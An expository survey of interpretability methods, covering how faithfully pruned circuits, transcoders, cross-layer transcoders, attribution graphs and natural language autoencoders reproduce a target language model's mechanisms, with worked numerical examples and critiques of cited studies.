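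The replication differed importantly from Gao and colleagues' method by using zero ablation instead of mean ablation. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The results are therefore strong evidence against choosing circuits only by size and loss, but weaker evidence against the particular circuits that Gao and colleagues published. They also aren't evidence against training with sparse weights, since the pruning may be the whole problem.

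In the discussion that followed, a researcher who works on splitting up networks by their weights reported similar problems. In a large network, pruning can choose ablations whose harmful effects cancel out, so that a few remaining nodes produce almost any desired output. The researcher's remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets that an adversary picks to do the most damage. A faithful circuit should keep working whichever of those nodes we ablate. An adversary that could choose different ablations for each input might break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise in that input, so the researcher makes it choose one set for a whole batch.

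## How closely do trained replacement models reproduce the target?

The circuits in the previous section consist of the target's own components, which can be hard to read. Replacement models swap some of these components for trained substitutes, so an explanation built from one can only be as good as its imitation of the target.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* and a transcoder have the same equations. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, which describes an open-source library for tracing circuits, write them as

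$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $h$ is a vector of activations from the target. The vector $z$ is much longer, often by a factor of 32 or more, and each entry is the activation of one feature. The function $\sigma$ ensures that no activation is negative. Each feature has an *encoder* direction (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which determines how active the feature is, and a *decoder* direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation.

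Suppose a feature has encoder direction (1, −1), bias −0.5 and decoder direction (4, 0). On the input (2, 1), its activation is $2 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.5$, so it adds (2, 0) to the output. On (1, 2), the same sum is −1.5, so its activation is zero and it adds nothing.

The difference lies in what $\hat{y}$ should match. A sparse autoencoder learns to reproduce $h$ itself, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce the output that an MLP computes from $h$. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders to minimise

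$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(h) - \hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the error. The second penalizes the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. For a sparse autoencoder, we replace $\mathrm{MLP}(h)$ with $h$.

The second term keeps only a few dozen or a few hundred features active on each token, so a researcher can inspect those and ignore the rest. Without it, a wide enough transcoder could copy the MLP's neurons, which would match the MLP perfectly but be no easier to read. To find out whether transcoder features are readable, Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random ones from a small language model and found a clear pattern in 41, compared with 38 for a sparse autoencoder. They judged all the features before learning which network each came from.

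Transcoders have another advantage for tracing circuits. A sparse autoencoder can describe the activations before and after an MLP, but the path between them still runs through thousands of neurons. A transcoder replaces those neurons. If feature $s$ has the decoder direction $d_s$ and a feature $t$ in a later layer has the encoder direction $e_t$, the direct contribution of $s$ to the input of $t$ is

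$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

Only $z_s$ depends on the prompt. In the example above, if a later feature has the encoder direction (0.5, 1), the dot product is 2, so an activation of 0.5 contributes 1. This calculation leaves out contributions that pass through attention heads, which need an extra term.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature can contribute to the MLP output of its own layer and of every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the MLP there,

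$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^k$$

JumpReLU leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the others to zero. The training loss is

$$\sum_\ell \|\hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell\|^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a^\ell_i\big)$$

where $\|W^\ell_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the length of all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined together, and $c$ is a constant. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very active feature costs little more than a moderately active one, and the penalty comes close to counting the active features.

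| Network | Input | What it learns to match |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | The same activations |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of that MLP |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream at every layer | The outputs of all MLPs, each from features in that layer and earlier ones |

### From a replacement model to a local one

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their replacement models keep the target's attention heads but replace its MLPs with the transcoder. After the first replaced layer, the transcoder receives activations that already contain its own errors. It was not trained on such activations, so the errors can grow from layer to layer.

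To study a single prompt, they remove this discrepancy by building a *local replacement model*. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, who apply the method to an image generator, list the three changes it makes to the target:

1. Each normalisation step divides by the same number as it did in the original run on this prompt, instead of calculating a new one.
2. Each attention head keeps the attention pattern it had on this prompt.
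3. Each MLP gives way to its transcoder plus an *error term*, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's output on this prompt.

None of these changes affects the output on that prompt. They make the model much simpler, because the only nonlinear step left is the one that decides whether each feature is active. Each feature's input is then an exact sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms, plus a constant.

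An *attribution graph* displays these sums. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the most likely next tokens, and each edge is one node's direct contribution to another. Ameisen and colleagues give the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and the model completes it with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" contribute to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these contribute to a feature that promotes "DAG". The researchers labeled each feature by looking at text on which it is active.

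Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The default settings remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers also group similar features by hand.

Freezing the attention patterns leaves a large gap in the explanation, because the graph shows what information the heads moved between positions but not why they attended to those positions. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt in which "Aunt Sally" occurs early and "Aunt" appears again at the end. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed only that the first "Sally" promotes another "Sally". Such a graph would also miss the two-head circuit that completes "Ada" with "Brill", since all of the interesting computation in that circuit determines where the heads attend.

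### Why an exact match on one prompt proves little

A local replacement model matches the target on its prompt no matter how bad the transcoder is. Suppose an MLP outputs the number 5. A fairly good transcoder outputs 3, so its error term is 2 and the total is 5. A useless transcoder that always outputs 0 has an error term of 5, so its total is also 5.

Now we change an earlier activation so that the MLP would output 9, and keep the error terms fixed. If the good transcoder's output rises to 6, its total is 8, close to the correct 9. The useless transcoder's total is still 5. Their totals were the same in the original run because the error terms made up for whatever the transcoders missed.

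Ameisen and colleagues define mechanistic faithfulness as how similarly the local replacement model and the target respond to changes. They compare the replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but may diverge from it further away.

Error terms also limit what a graph can explain. They feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware with garbled words, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the garbled words were error terms, so they could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

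### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure compares one layer's output $y$ with its reconstruction $\hat{y}$. The *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU) is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \hat{y}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar{y}\|^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average output. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always guessing the average scores 1. Scores above 1 are worse than guessing the average.

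Two other measures compare final outputs. One is the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the target and those of the replacement model, run without error terms. The other is *top-token agreement*, the share of prompts on which both models give the highest probability to the same token. Top-token agreement can understate or overstate how close the models are. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, and the replacement gives them 0.37 and 0.38, the models count as disagreeing although their probabilities are very close. If the target gives a token 0.99 and the replacement gives it 0.51, they count as agreeing despite the large difference.

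The last two measures describe an attribution graph that includes its error terms. To calculate them, we ignore the signs of the edge weights and rescale the weights of the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights.

- The *replacement score* is the share of the total path strength reaching the output that starts at the prompt's tokens. The rest starts at error terms.
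- The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more.

As an invented example, suppose the output gets 0.75 of its input from one feature and 0.25 from an error term. The feature gets 0.6 of its input from a token and 0.4 from another error term. The replacement score is $0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.45$. For the completeness score, the output has a weight of 1 and the feature has a weight of 0.75, which gives

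$$\frac{1 \times 0.75 + 0.75 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.75} \approx 0.69$$

The replacement score falls quickly on long paths because each step loses something to error terms. If 80% of the input at each step comes from features or tokens, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four steps keeps 41%. This probably explains much of the advantage of cross-layer transcoders. On one example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report these scores for the 18-layer model:

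| | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

On another prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. A shorter path scores better, but it may skip steps that the target takes.

### Agreement of 50% and agreement of 98.7%

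The largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and an average of 88 were active on each token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs at once, with no error terms, the replacement model's top token matched the target's on about 50% of prompts.

This was a demanding test. The prompts were varied excerpts of the kind of text used in training. To exclude trivial predictions, which a replacement model can get right despite large errors, the researchers kept only prompts where the target predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Dunefsky and colleagues used an easier test in 2024. They replaced one MLP at a time and measured how much the model's loss rose, so errors could not build up across layers.

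The 50% figure applies only to the 18-layer model. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its reconstruction error was higher, at 21.7%.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, report a much higher figure. They study systems that let a language model store facts from conversations and look them up later. For one target, the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters), the replacement model had the same top token 98.7% of the time, with an average KL divergence of only 0.0004.

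| | Ameisen and colleagues | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 18-layer research model | Qwen-3 0.6B |
| Replacement | One cross-layer transcoder | A separate transcoder for each layer |
| Prompts | Varied excerpts of text | 50 for each of three memory tasks |
| Token compared | Correct predictions with under 80% confidence | The first token after a fixed opening |
| Top-token agreement | About 50% | 98.7% |

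These results don't show that replacement models became almost perfect between 2025 and 2026. The prompts in the second test followed three templates, and in one task the model only had to choose between adding, updating, deleting and leaving a stored fact. A replacement model that always gave the most common answer might agree with the target quite often. Mao and colleagues also don't describe any limit on the target's confidence. The test had 150 prompts in total, so 98.7% agreement means that the two models disagreed on two prompts, and the 97.3% reported for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters means they disagreed on four.

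They also don't say whether they removed the error terms for the test. If they kept them, the error terms would guarantee near-perfect agreement, and we could learn nothing about the transcoders from the 98.7%.

Mao and colleagues found no circuit in the 0.6B model for extracting facts or answering from them, because ablating the ten most important features had no detectable effect. They take the 98.7% top-token agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason. But matching the top token doesn't guarantee that the transcoders captured the relevant computation as separate features, so the model could still have such a circuit.

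### Testing predictions on the target

To test an attribution graph, researchers change a feature's activation and add the resulting difference to the target's own MLP output. If they turn off the feature from the first example, they subtract (2, 0). Then they run the rest of the target and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

Cross-layer features complicate this because each one contributes to many layers. If we made the change separately at every layer, we could count it twice, because the change at an early layer already affects the MLPs after it. Ameisen and colleagues calculate the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance, hold them fixed, and let the target run freely in the layers after that range.

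One test used Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". According to the replacement model's graph, one path works out the last digit of the sum while others estimate its rough size. Reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98, which has the last digit we would get from 9 + 9. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 instead gave 91, although 6 + 6 would have given 92. Both changes altered only the last digit, which supports the split between the last digit and the rough size, but the new digit didn't follow a simple rule.

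Such tests are easier to pass than they seem. With the attention patterns frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows almost automatically from the weights. If the graph shows feature A activating B, which activates C, then suppressing A will suppress B almost by construction, and only the effect on C is a real test. The researchers also usually changed groups of features together and chose the layers where the effect was largest. They often had to set features well below zero to change the output much. They acknowledge that this validation is very coarse.

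They also measured agreement more systematically by ablating every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and comparing the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ordered the effects by size perfectly. This is good evidence that the graphs can identify which features affect each other. But the comparison ignores whether an effect was positive or negative, and it includes direct effects, which probably raise the correlation.

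The strictest test is to make the same change in the target and in the local replacement model, then compare the effects on later layers. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two effects of equal size with a cosine of 0.8 would have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, so the early error is mostly in direction, not size.

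Over more layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes diverged badly, more so for larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes this, because the target rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model can't. A claim about a feature's effect a layer or two later therefore has much better support than one about its effect many layers later, unless someone has tested the later effect on the target.

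### When neurons do better than transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether replacement models need transcoders. They kept only the few dozen most active neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, this replacement did badly on both kinds of measure, with a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1.

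They then trained one linear map for each layer. If $y_k$ is the combined output of the $k$ neurons that remain, the new output is

$$\hat{y} = W y_k + b$$

This in effect gives each neuron a new output direction, while the target's own weights still determine when it is active. The KL divergence then fell below that of transcoders, although the FVU remained substantially higher. The researchers also found in other models that the neurons reconstructed the activations less accurately than transcoders but matched the target's predictions better.

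To see how this can happen, imagine an MLP whose output has two independent coordinates. The first has a variance of 99 and no effect on the prediction. The second has a variance of 1 and determines the prediction completely. Consider two proxies:

| Proxy | FVU | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first coordinate, replaces the second with its average | 1% | The same on every input |
| Copies the second coordinate, replaces the first with its average | 99% | Always matches the target |

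FVU weights squared error equally in every direction, but the rest of the network may amplify a small error in one direction and be unaffected by a large one in another. A low FVU is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for matching the target's output.

Adding trained terms to the neurons, such as a direct connection from the layer's input, improved reconstruction, as measured by FVU, but not the KL divergence of the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. They say in the main text that the added terms close some of the gap in FVU, but in an appendix they report that neurons with the direct connection outperform transcoders on FVU too.

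The comparison isn't quite fair to transcoders, because the linear maps were trained partly on KL divergence, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only on reconstruction and sparsity. A transcoder with the same extra training might well match them. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the measures than about whether neurons or transcoder features are better units.

Training a replacement model to reconstruct the target's activations can still be useful. Ameisen and colleagues do this for every layer, partly because they hope it will keep the replacement's steps close to the target's.

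Shabalin and Piotrowski also examined the features of 13 published transcoders. Many were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching encoder and decoder directions. In Google's transcoders for Gemma 3, measured about two thirds of the way through each model, these near copies made up 5.9% of the features and 57.9% of all feature activations for the 1-billion-parameter model. For the 27-billion-parameter model, they made up 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations.

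These copies also explained most of the similarity in how a transcoder and its MLP respond to small input changes. Each response can be written as a matrix (the *Jacobian*) that gives the effect of each input number on each output number. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the two matrices was about 0.3, where 1 means identical apart from overall strength. The similarity was the same using the neuron copies alone, but only about 0.05 using the remaining features. A transcoder can thus reconstruct a layer's output while responding quite differently when its input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test larger interventions, for which the results might differ.

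Transcoders still represented narrow concepts better than neurons did. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers selected the feature that best detected the phrase and checked whether the phrase appeared in the text that activated that feature most strongly. It did for 75.6% of the phrases with a transcoder, but for almost none with neurons.

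## Can a proxy match the target's outputs through a different mechanism?

Two programs can sort a list in different ways and always return the same result. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) uses this comparison to explain why a transcoder may not have learned the mechanism of the layer it replaces. A sparse autoencoder only has to describe what a layer's activations contain, and many descriptions can be useful. A transcoder replaces a step of the computation, so it can have readable features and accurate outputs and still misrepresent how the step works. Olah calls the work very preliminary and asks readers to place low confidence in it, but the toy model is small enough to follow by hand.

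### A transcoder that memorises an input

The target takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two neurons for each number $x_i$:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If $x_i = -0.5$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.5. In the training inputs, some numbers are zero and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these inputs with a tanh sparsity penalty, like the one in circuit tracing, learned almost exactly the target's neurons.

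Olah then replaced about 5% of the inputs with copies of one fixed input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The target treats $p$ like any other input, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, which adds this to the output:

$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(m\,p \cdot x - b)$$

Here $m$ and $b$ are learned constants. The feature is active on $p$ and outputs $p$. Olah calls it a *datapoint feature*. The features for the first three numbers also changed, so that they stayed inactive on $p$.

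Consider an example with invented weights, using only the first three numbers and only inputs without negative numbers, so that the target returns its input unchanged. Let $m = 1$ and $b = 2$, and let the feature for $x_1$ compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.6x_2 - 0.6x_3)$, with matching features for $x_2$ and $x_3$.

| Input | Target | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
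| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 0) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |

A transcoder that copied the target's neurons would have three active features on $p$. This transcoder has only one, which saves two active features on 5% of the inputs. It makes mistakes on inputs like (1, 1, 0), but if each number is nonzero 5% of the time, only about 0.7% of ordinary inputs have two or more nonzero numbers among the first three. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, the saving outweighs the errors. The saving grows with both the penalty's strength and the frequency of $p$, which fits Olah's finding that the product of the two determined whether datapoint features formed.

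Real language models probably memorise some of their training data, and a transcoder should then have datapoint features. But such a feature looks the same whether the target memorised the data or only the transcoder did.

### Matching derivatives as well as outputs

The table suggests a way to catch the mistake. On $p$ the outputs agree, but if we lower $x_1$ to 0.9, the target lowers only its first output and the transcoder lowers all three. Their Jacobians, the matrices of such effects, record this difference. For the first three numbers at $p$, they are

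$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Jacobian matching* adds the squared difference between them to the transcoder's training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|_F^2$$

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries, so here it equals 6. Computing every entry would be very expensive for a large layer. Olah therefore multiplies both matrices by a random vector $v$ and uses

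$$\mathbb{E}_v\; K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\|^2$$

which has the same value for a suitable constant $K$. If each entry of $v$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, $K$ is 1. The squared difference in our example is then 12 for a quarter of the possible vectors and 4 for the others, which again averages 6.

In Olah's toy model, this penalty removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the first three numbers still didn't quite match the target's neurons.

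A transcoder might also exploit the sparsity penalty by using features with large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to some sparsity penalties, but they can change the Jacobian a lot. The tanh penalty makes this less effective because it comes closer to counting active features.

A perfect match is also not necessarily the right goal. Suppose a network represents one feature using ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for that feature and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons do. A faithful transcoder should ignore the small ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders matched the MLP's Jacobian only through features that copy single neurons. It is hard to judge how serious this is, because Olah doesn't say how close a match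 to expect. They also found that features unlike any single neuron stayed closer to their random starting weights during training. By changing the training, they could turn such features into combinations of a few neurons with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. So reconstruction accuracy alone does not closely determine which features a transcoder learns.

In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* (2023), Wu, Lubana and colleagues tested Jacobian matching, which was already used in distillation. They trained "student" networks to imitate "teacher" networks on images with up to three clues to the right label: a photograph, a picture of clothing, and the position of a box of random pixels. If the box appeared only in the student's training images, the student could learn to match the teacher's outputs by using the box's position. Jacobian matching made students less likely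 to pick up such new clues and more likely to keep the teacher's. But the effects were subtle, and the outputs of student and teacher sometimes diverged more when their training images contained different clues. Wu and colleagues compared derivatives of the final output with respect to the image, which can show whether two networks rely on the same part of an image but not whether they process it in the same steps.

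### A chain of two steps rewritten as one

Olah notes that an ordinary transcoder can't diverge very far from its target. It has to reproduce each layer's output using only one nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom, because a feature in an early layer can supply part of a later layer's output.

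*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. The target computes

$$(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where each input is 1 or −1, and $a$ XOR $b$ is true if $a$ and $b$ differ. The researchers chose the weights by hand. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

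The second layer combines them:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), both XORs are true, so $e$ and $g$ are 1 and the output $i$ is also 1. If we change $c$ to −1, then $g$ becomes 0 and so does $i$.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but its second-layer features were never active. Eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them each detected one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and supplied both the intermediate values and the final result. The other four detected cases where one of the XORs is false. When the researchers instead trained a separate transcoder for each layer, the second one computed its output from the intermediate values, as the target does.

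An attribution graph of the cross-layer version would therefore connect the inputs directly to $i$. But on the input (1, −1, 1, −1), if we set $e$ to zero between the two layers, the target's $i$ drops from 1 to 0, while the proxy's $i$ stays at 1.

The proposed explanation for this is that the sparsity penalty rises very little when an active feature contributes to more layers. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature contributes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 for each, the joined vector has length 3, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each would have a total length of 9. The tanh function in the penalty reduces the increase further.

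This doesn't fully explain the toy model, though it may well be true of large models. A transcoder that copied the target's five neurons would have three active features on the four inputs that make the expression true, one on the eight inputs with a single true XOR, and none on the other four. That averages 1.25 active features per input, while the transcoder the researchers trained averaged about 2. The penalty isn't an exact count of active features, but it seems the faithful solution would have had a lower penalty. The toy model is therefore better evidence that training can end in an unfaithful solution than that the sparsity penalty favors one.

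The researchers suggest penalising each layer's decoder vector separately, so that nine layers would incur a penalty of 9, or limiting how many layers ahead a feature can contribute. They hadn't tested either change systematically. Someone who tried a version of the first change on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

The evidence from real language models is indirect. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while similarly trained separate transcoders for each layer had similar numbers throughout. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contributions to the most likely next token came from the first two layers, while separate transcoders contributed about equally at every depth. Different teams trained the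 two kinds of transcoder for Gemma, so other differences in training could be partly responsible. Even a faithful cross-layer transcoder should show some concentration in early layers, because it is meant to represent a persistent feature once, where it first appears.

The graphs differed in a more specific way on the MIT License, a standard software licence that Gemma can complete from memory. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the next word is "sell". The graph from the separate transcoders contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs, alongside features for words related to selling. The graph from the cross-layer transcoder connected the answer mostly to features for individual words in the earliest layers, as if the model had memorised the sequence. When the researchers reversed the verb features in the target, it predicted "selling", and the same change had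 a similar effect on an invented licence. They found no counterpart to these verb features in the cross-layer transcoder.

This shows that the verb features can influence the model's answer and that they aren't specific to one licence. But without the intervention, the model might still produce "sell" through a different mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that the cross-layer transcoder could describe this example correctly, and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the separate transcoders.

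### Would new inputs reveal the difference?

One researcher discussing the Boolean toy suggested testing both networks on numbers other than 1 and −1, and said an unfaithful proxy matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. One of the toy's creators replied that two networks could multiply numbers by different methods, such as repeated addition and long multiplication, and still agree on every input.

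The toy can illustrate both positions. Here is a one-step proxy for $i$, invented for this purpose. It adds up four units, one for each choice of signs:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pm(a - b) \pm (c - d) - 3\big)$$

This proxy agrees with the target on the 16 training inputs and whenever all four inputs are between −1 and 1. In that range, $a - b$ and $c - d$ have absolute values of at most 2, and both the target and the proxy return $|a - b| + |c - d| - 3$ if this is positive and zero otherwise. They disagree on some inputs outside the range. On (1.5, −1.5, 0, 0), the target has $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but the proxy returns 0.

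New inputs can reveal a different mechanism, but only if we happen to choose the right ones. Setting $e$ to zero reveals the difference on an input from the training set. The one-step proxy is good enough if we only want to predict the output for inputs between −1 and 1, but it would mislead us if we wanted to stop the target from returning 1, because it implies that removing $e$ has no effect.

### Testing proxies on a language model with known components

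Researchers can check a proxy against a toy model because they wrote the toy model's weights. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) made a similar check possible on natural language. It describes a five-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute to its output at any position, so the output is a sum of at most eight known directions. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are designed to find this kind of structure.

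The neurons are also easier to interpret than those of an ordinary transformer with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues asked a language model to describe individual neurons and then use the descriptions to predict when the neurons would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the ordinary transformer.

They trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both 8,192 features with eight active at a time. To measure how well each recovered the neurons, they took each true output direction $u_i$, found the learned direction $r_j$ closest to it, and averaged the similarities:

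$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

| | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity to the true output directions | 0.465 | 0.709 |

Even the transcoder's features are far from the neurons. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and one of 0.465 to about 62 degrees. Random directions would score about 0.24, because the measure picks the best of 8,192 candidates for each neuron. Both methods beat that baseline, so they found something real, but an error of only 1% didn't mean that the transcoder had found the target's components.

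The sparse autoencoder's result is surprising because the setup suits it well. It assumes that activations are sums of a few fixed directions, which is true here by construction, and it had enough features to represent every neuron exactly. Its task was also easier because it receives the activations it has to reproduce. The transcoder still did better with other numbers of active features and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity. For example, when only four features could be active, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378.

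Korznikov and colleagues' results support the claim that a transcoder's training objective makes the convenient but unfaithful solutions available to a sparse autoencoder less common. They conclude that it prevents these solutions, which is a stronger claim than their results support. The average could also come from a mix of neurons that the transcoder recovered almost perfectly and others that it missed. The components of an ordinary transformer, in which many neurons are active at once, may be harder to recover.

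### Proxies made of words

A proxy can also be a piece of text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modified copies of a language model together. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector and describes it in English. The *reconstructor* reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error between the original and the reconstruction. This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the verbaliser first learns from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps its style close to that of the summaries. For three Claude models, the reconstructions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

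Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this score can't show that a description is true. In their example, a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part *identifies* the state, which may be enough for the reconstructor. The second part *characterises* the state by describing what it does. If we replace the second part with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only if the new words change the reconstructed vector, so a false description can score as well as a true one.

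In circuit tracing, researchers can test a proposed mechanism by changing features inside the model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the attribution graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then answered "Austin". When researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about the role of the Texas feature, this test could have shown it. A reconstruction score, by contrast, involves no prediction about what the model will do.

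The argument is right about what the score measures, but true claims might still tend to give better reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error more than deleting false ones, and among false claims, deleting those related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated ones. The score therefore gives some information about truth. But the trends were noisy, and all the claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. The rate of invented details also stayed about the same during training.

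Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, reports that descriptions become more informative as reconstruction improves. This is compatible with a constant rate of invented details, because a description can gain true details without becoming more reliable.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested more directly whether training favours plausible descriptions. Some verbalisers started out producing plausible descriptions and others implausible ones, such as that a baking recipe is about dogs. During training, plausibility fell from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and rose only from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second. If the reward strongly favoured true descriptions, both groups should have improved substantially. The researchers say the results cast doubt on the method if they hold at larger scale. They avoid calling implausible descriptions false because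 they can't rule out that one correctly describes the computation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had stronger evidence for some of their descriptions because they also tested them in other ways. According to one description, the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the support for the description came from the intervention, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong description that led to the same vector.

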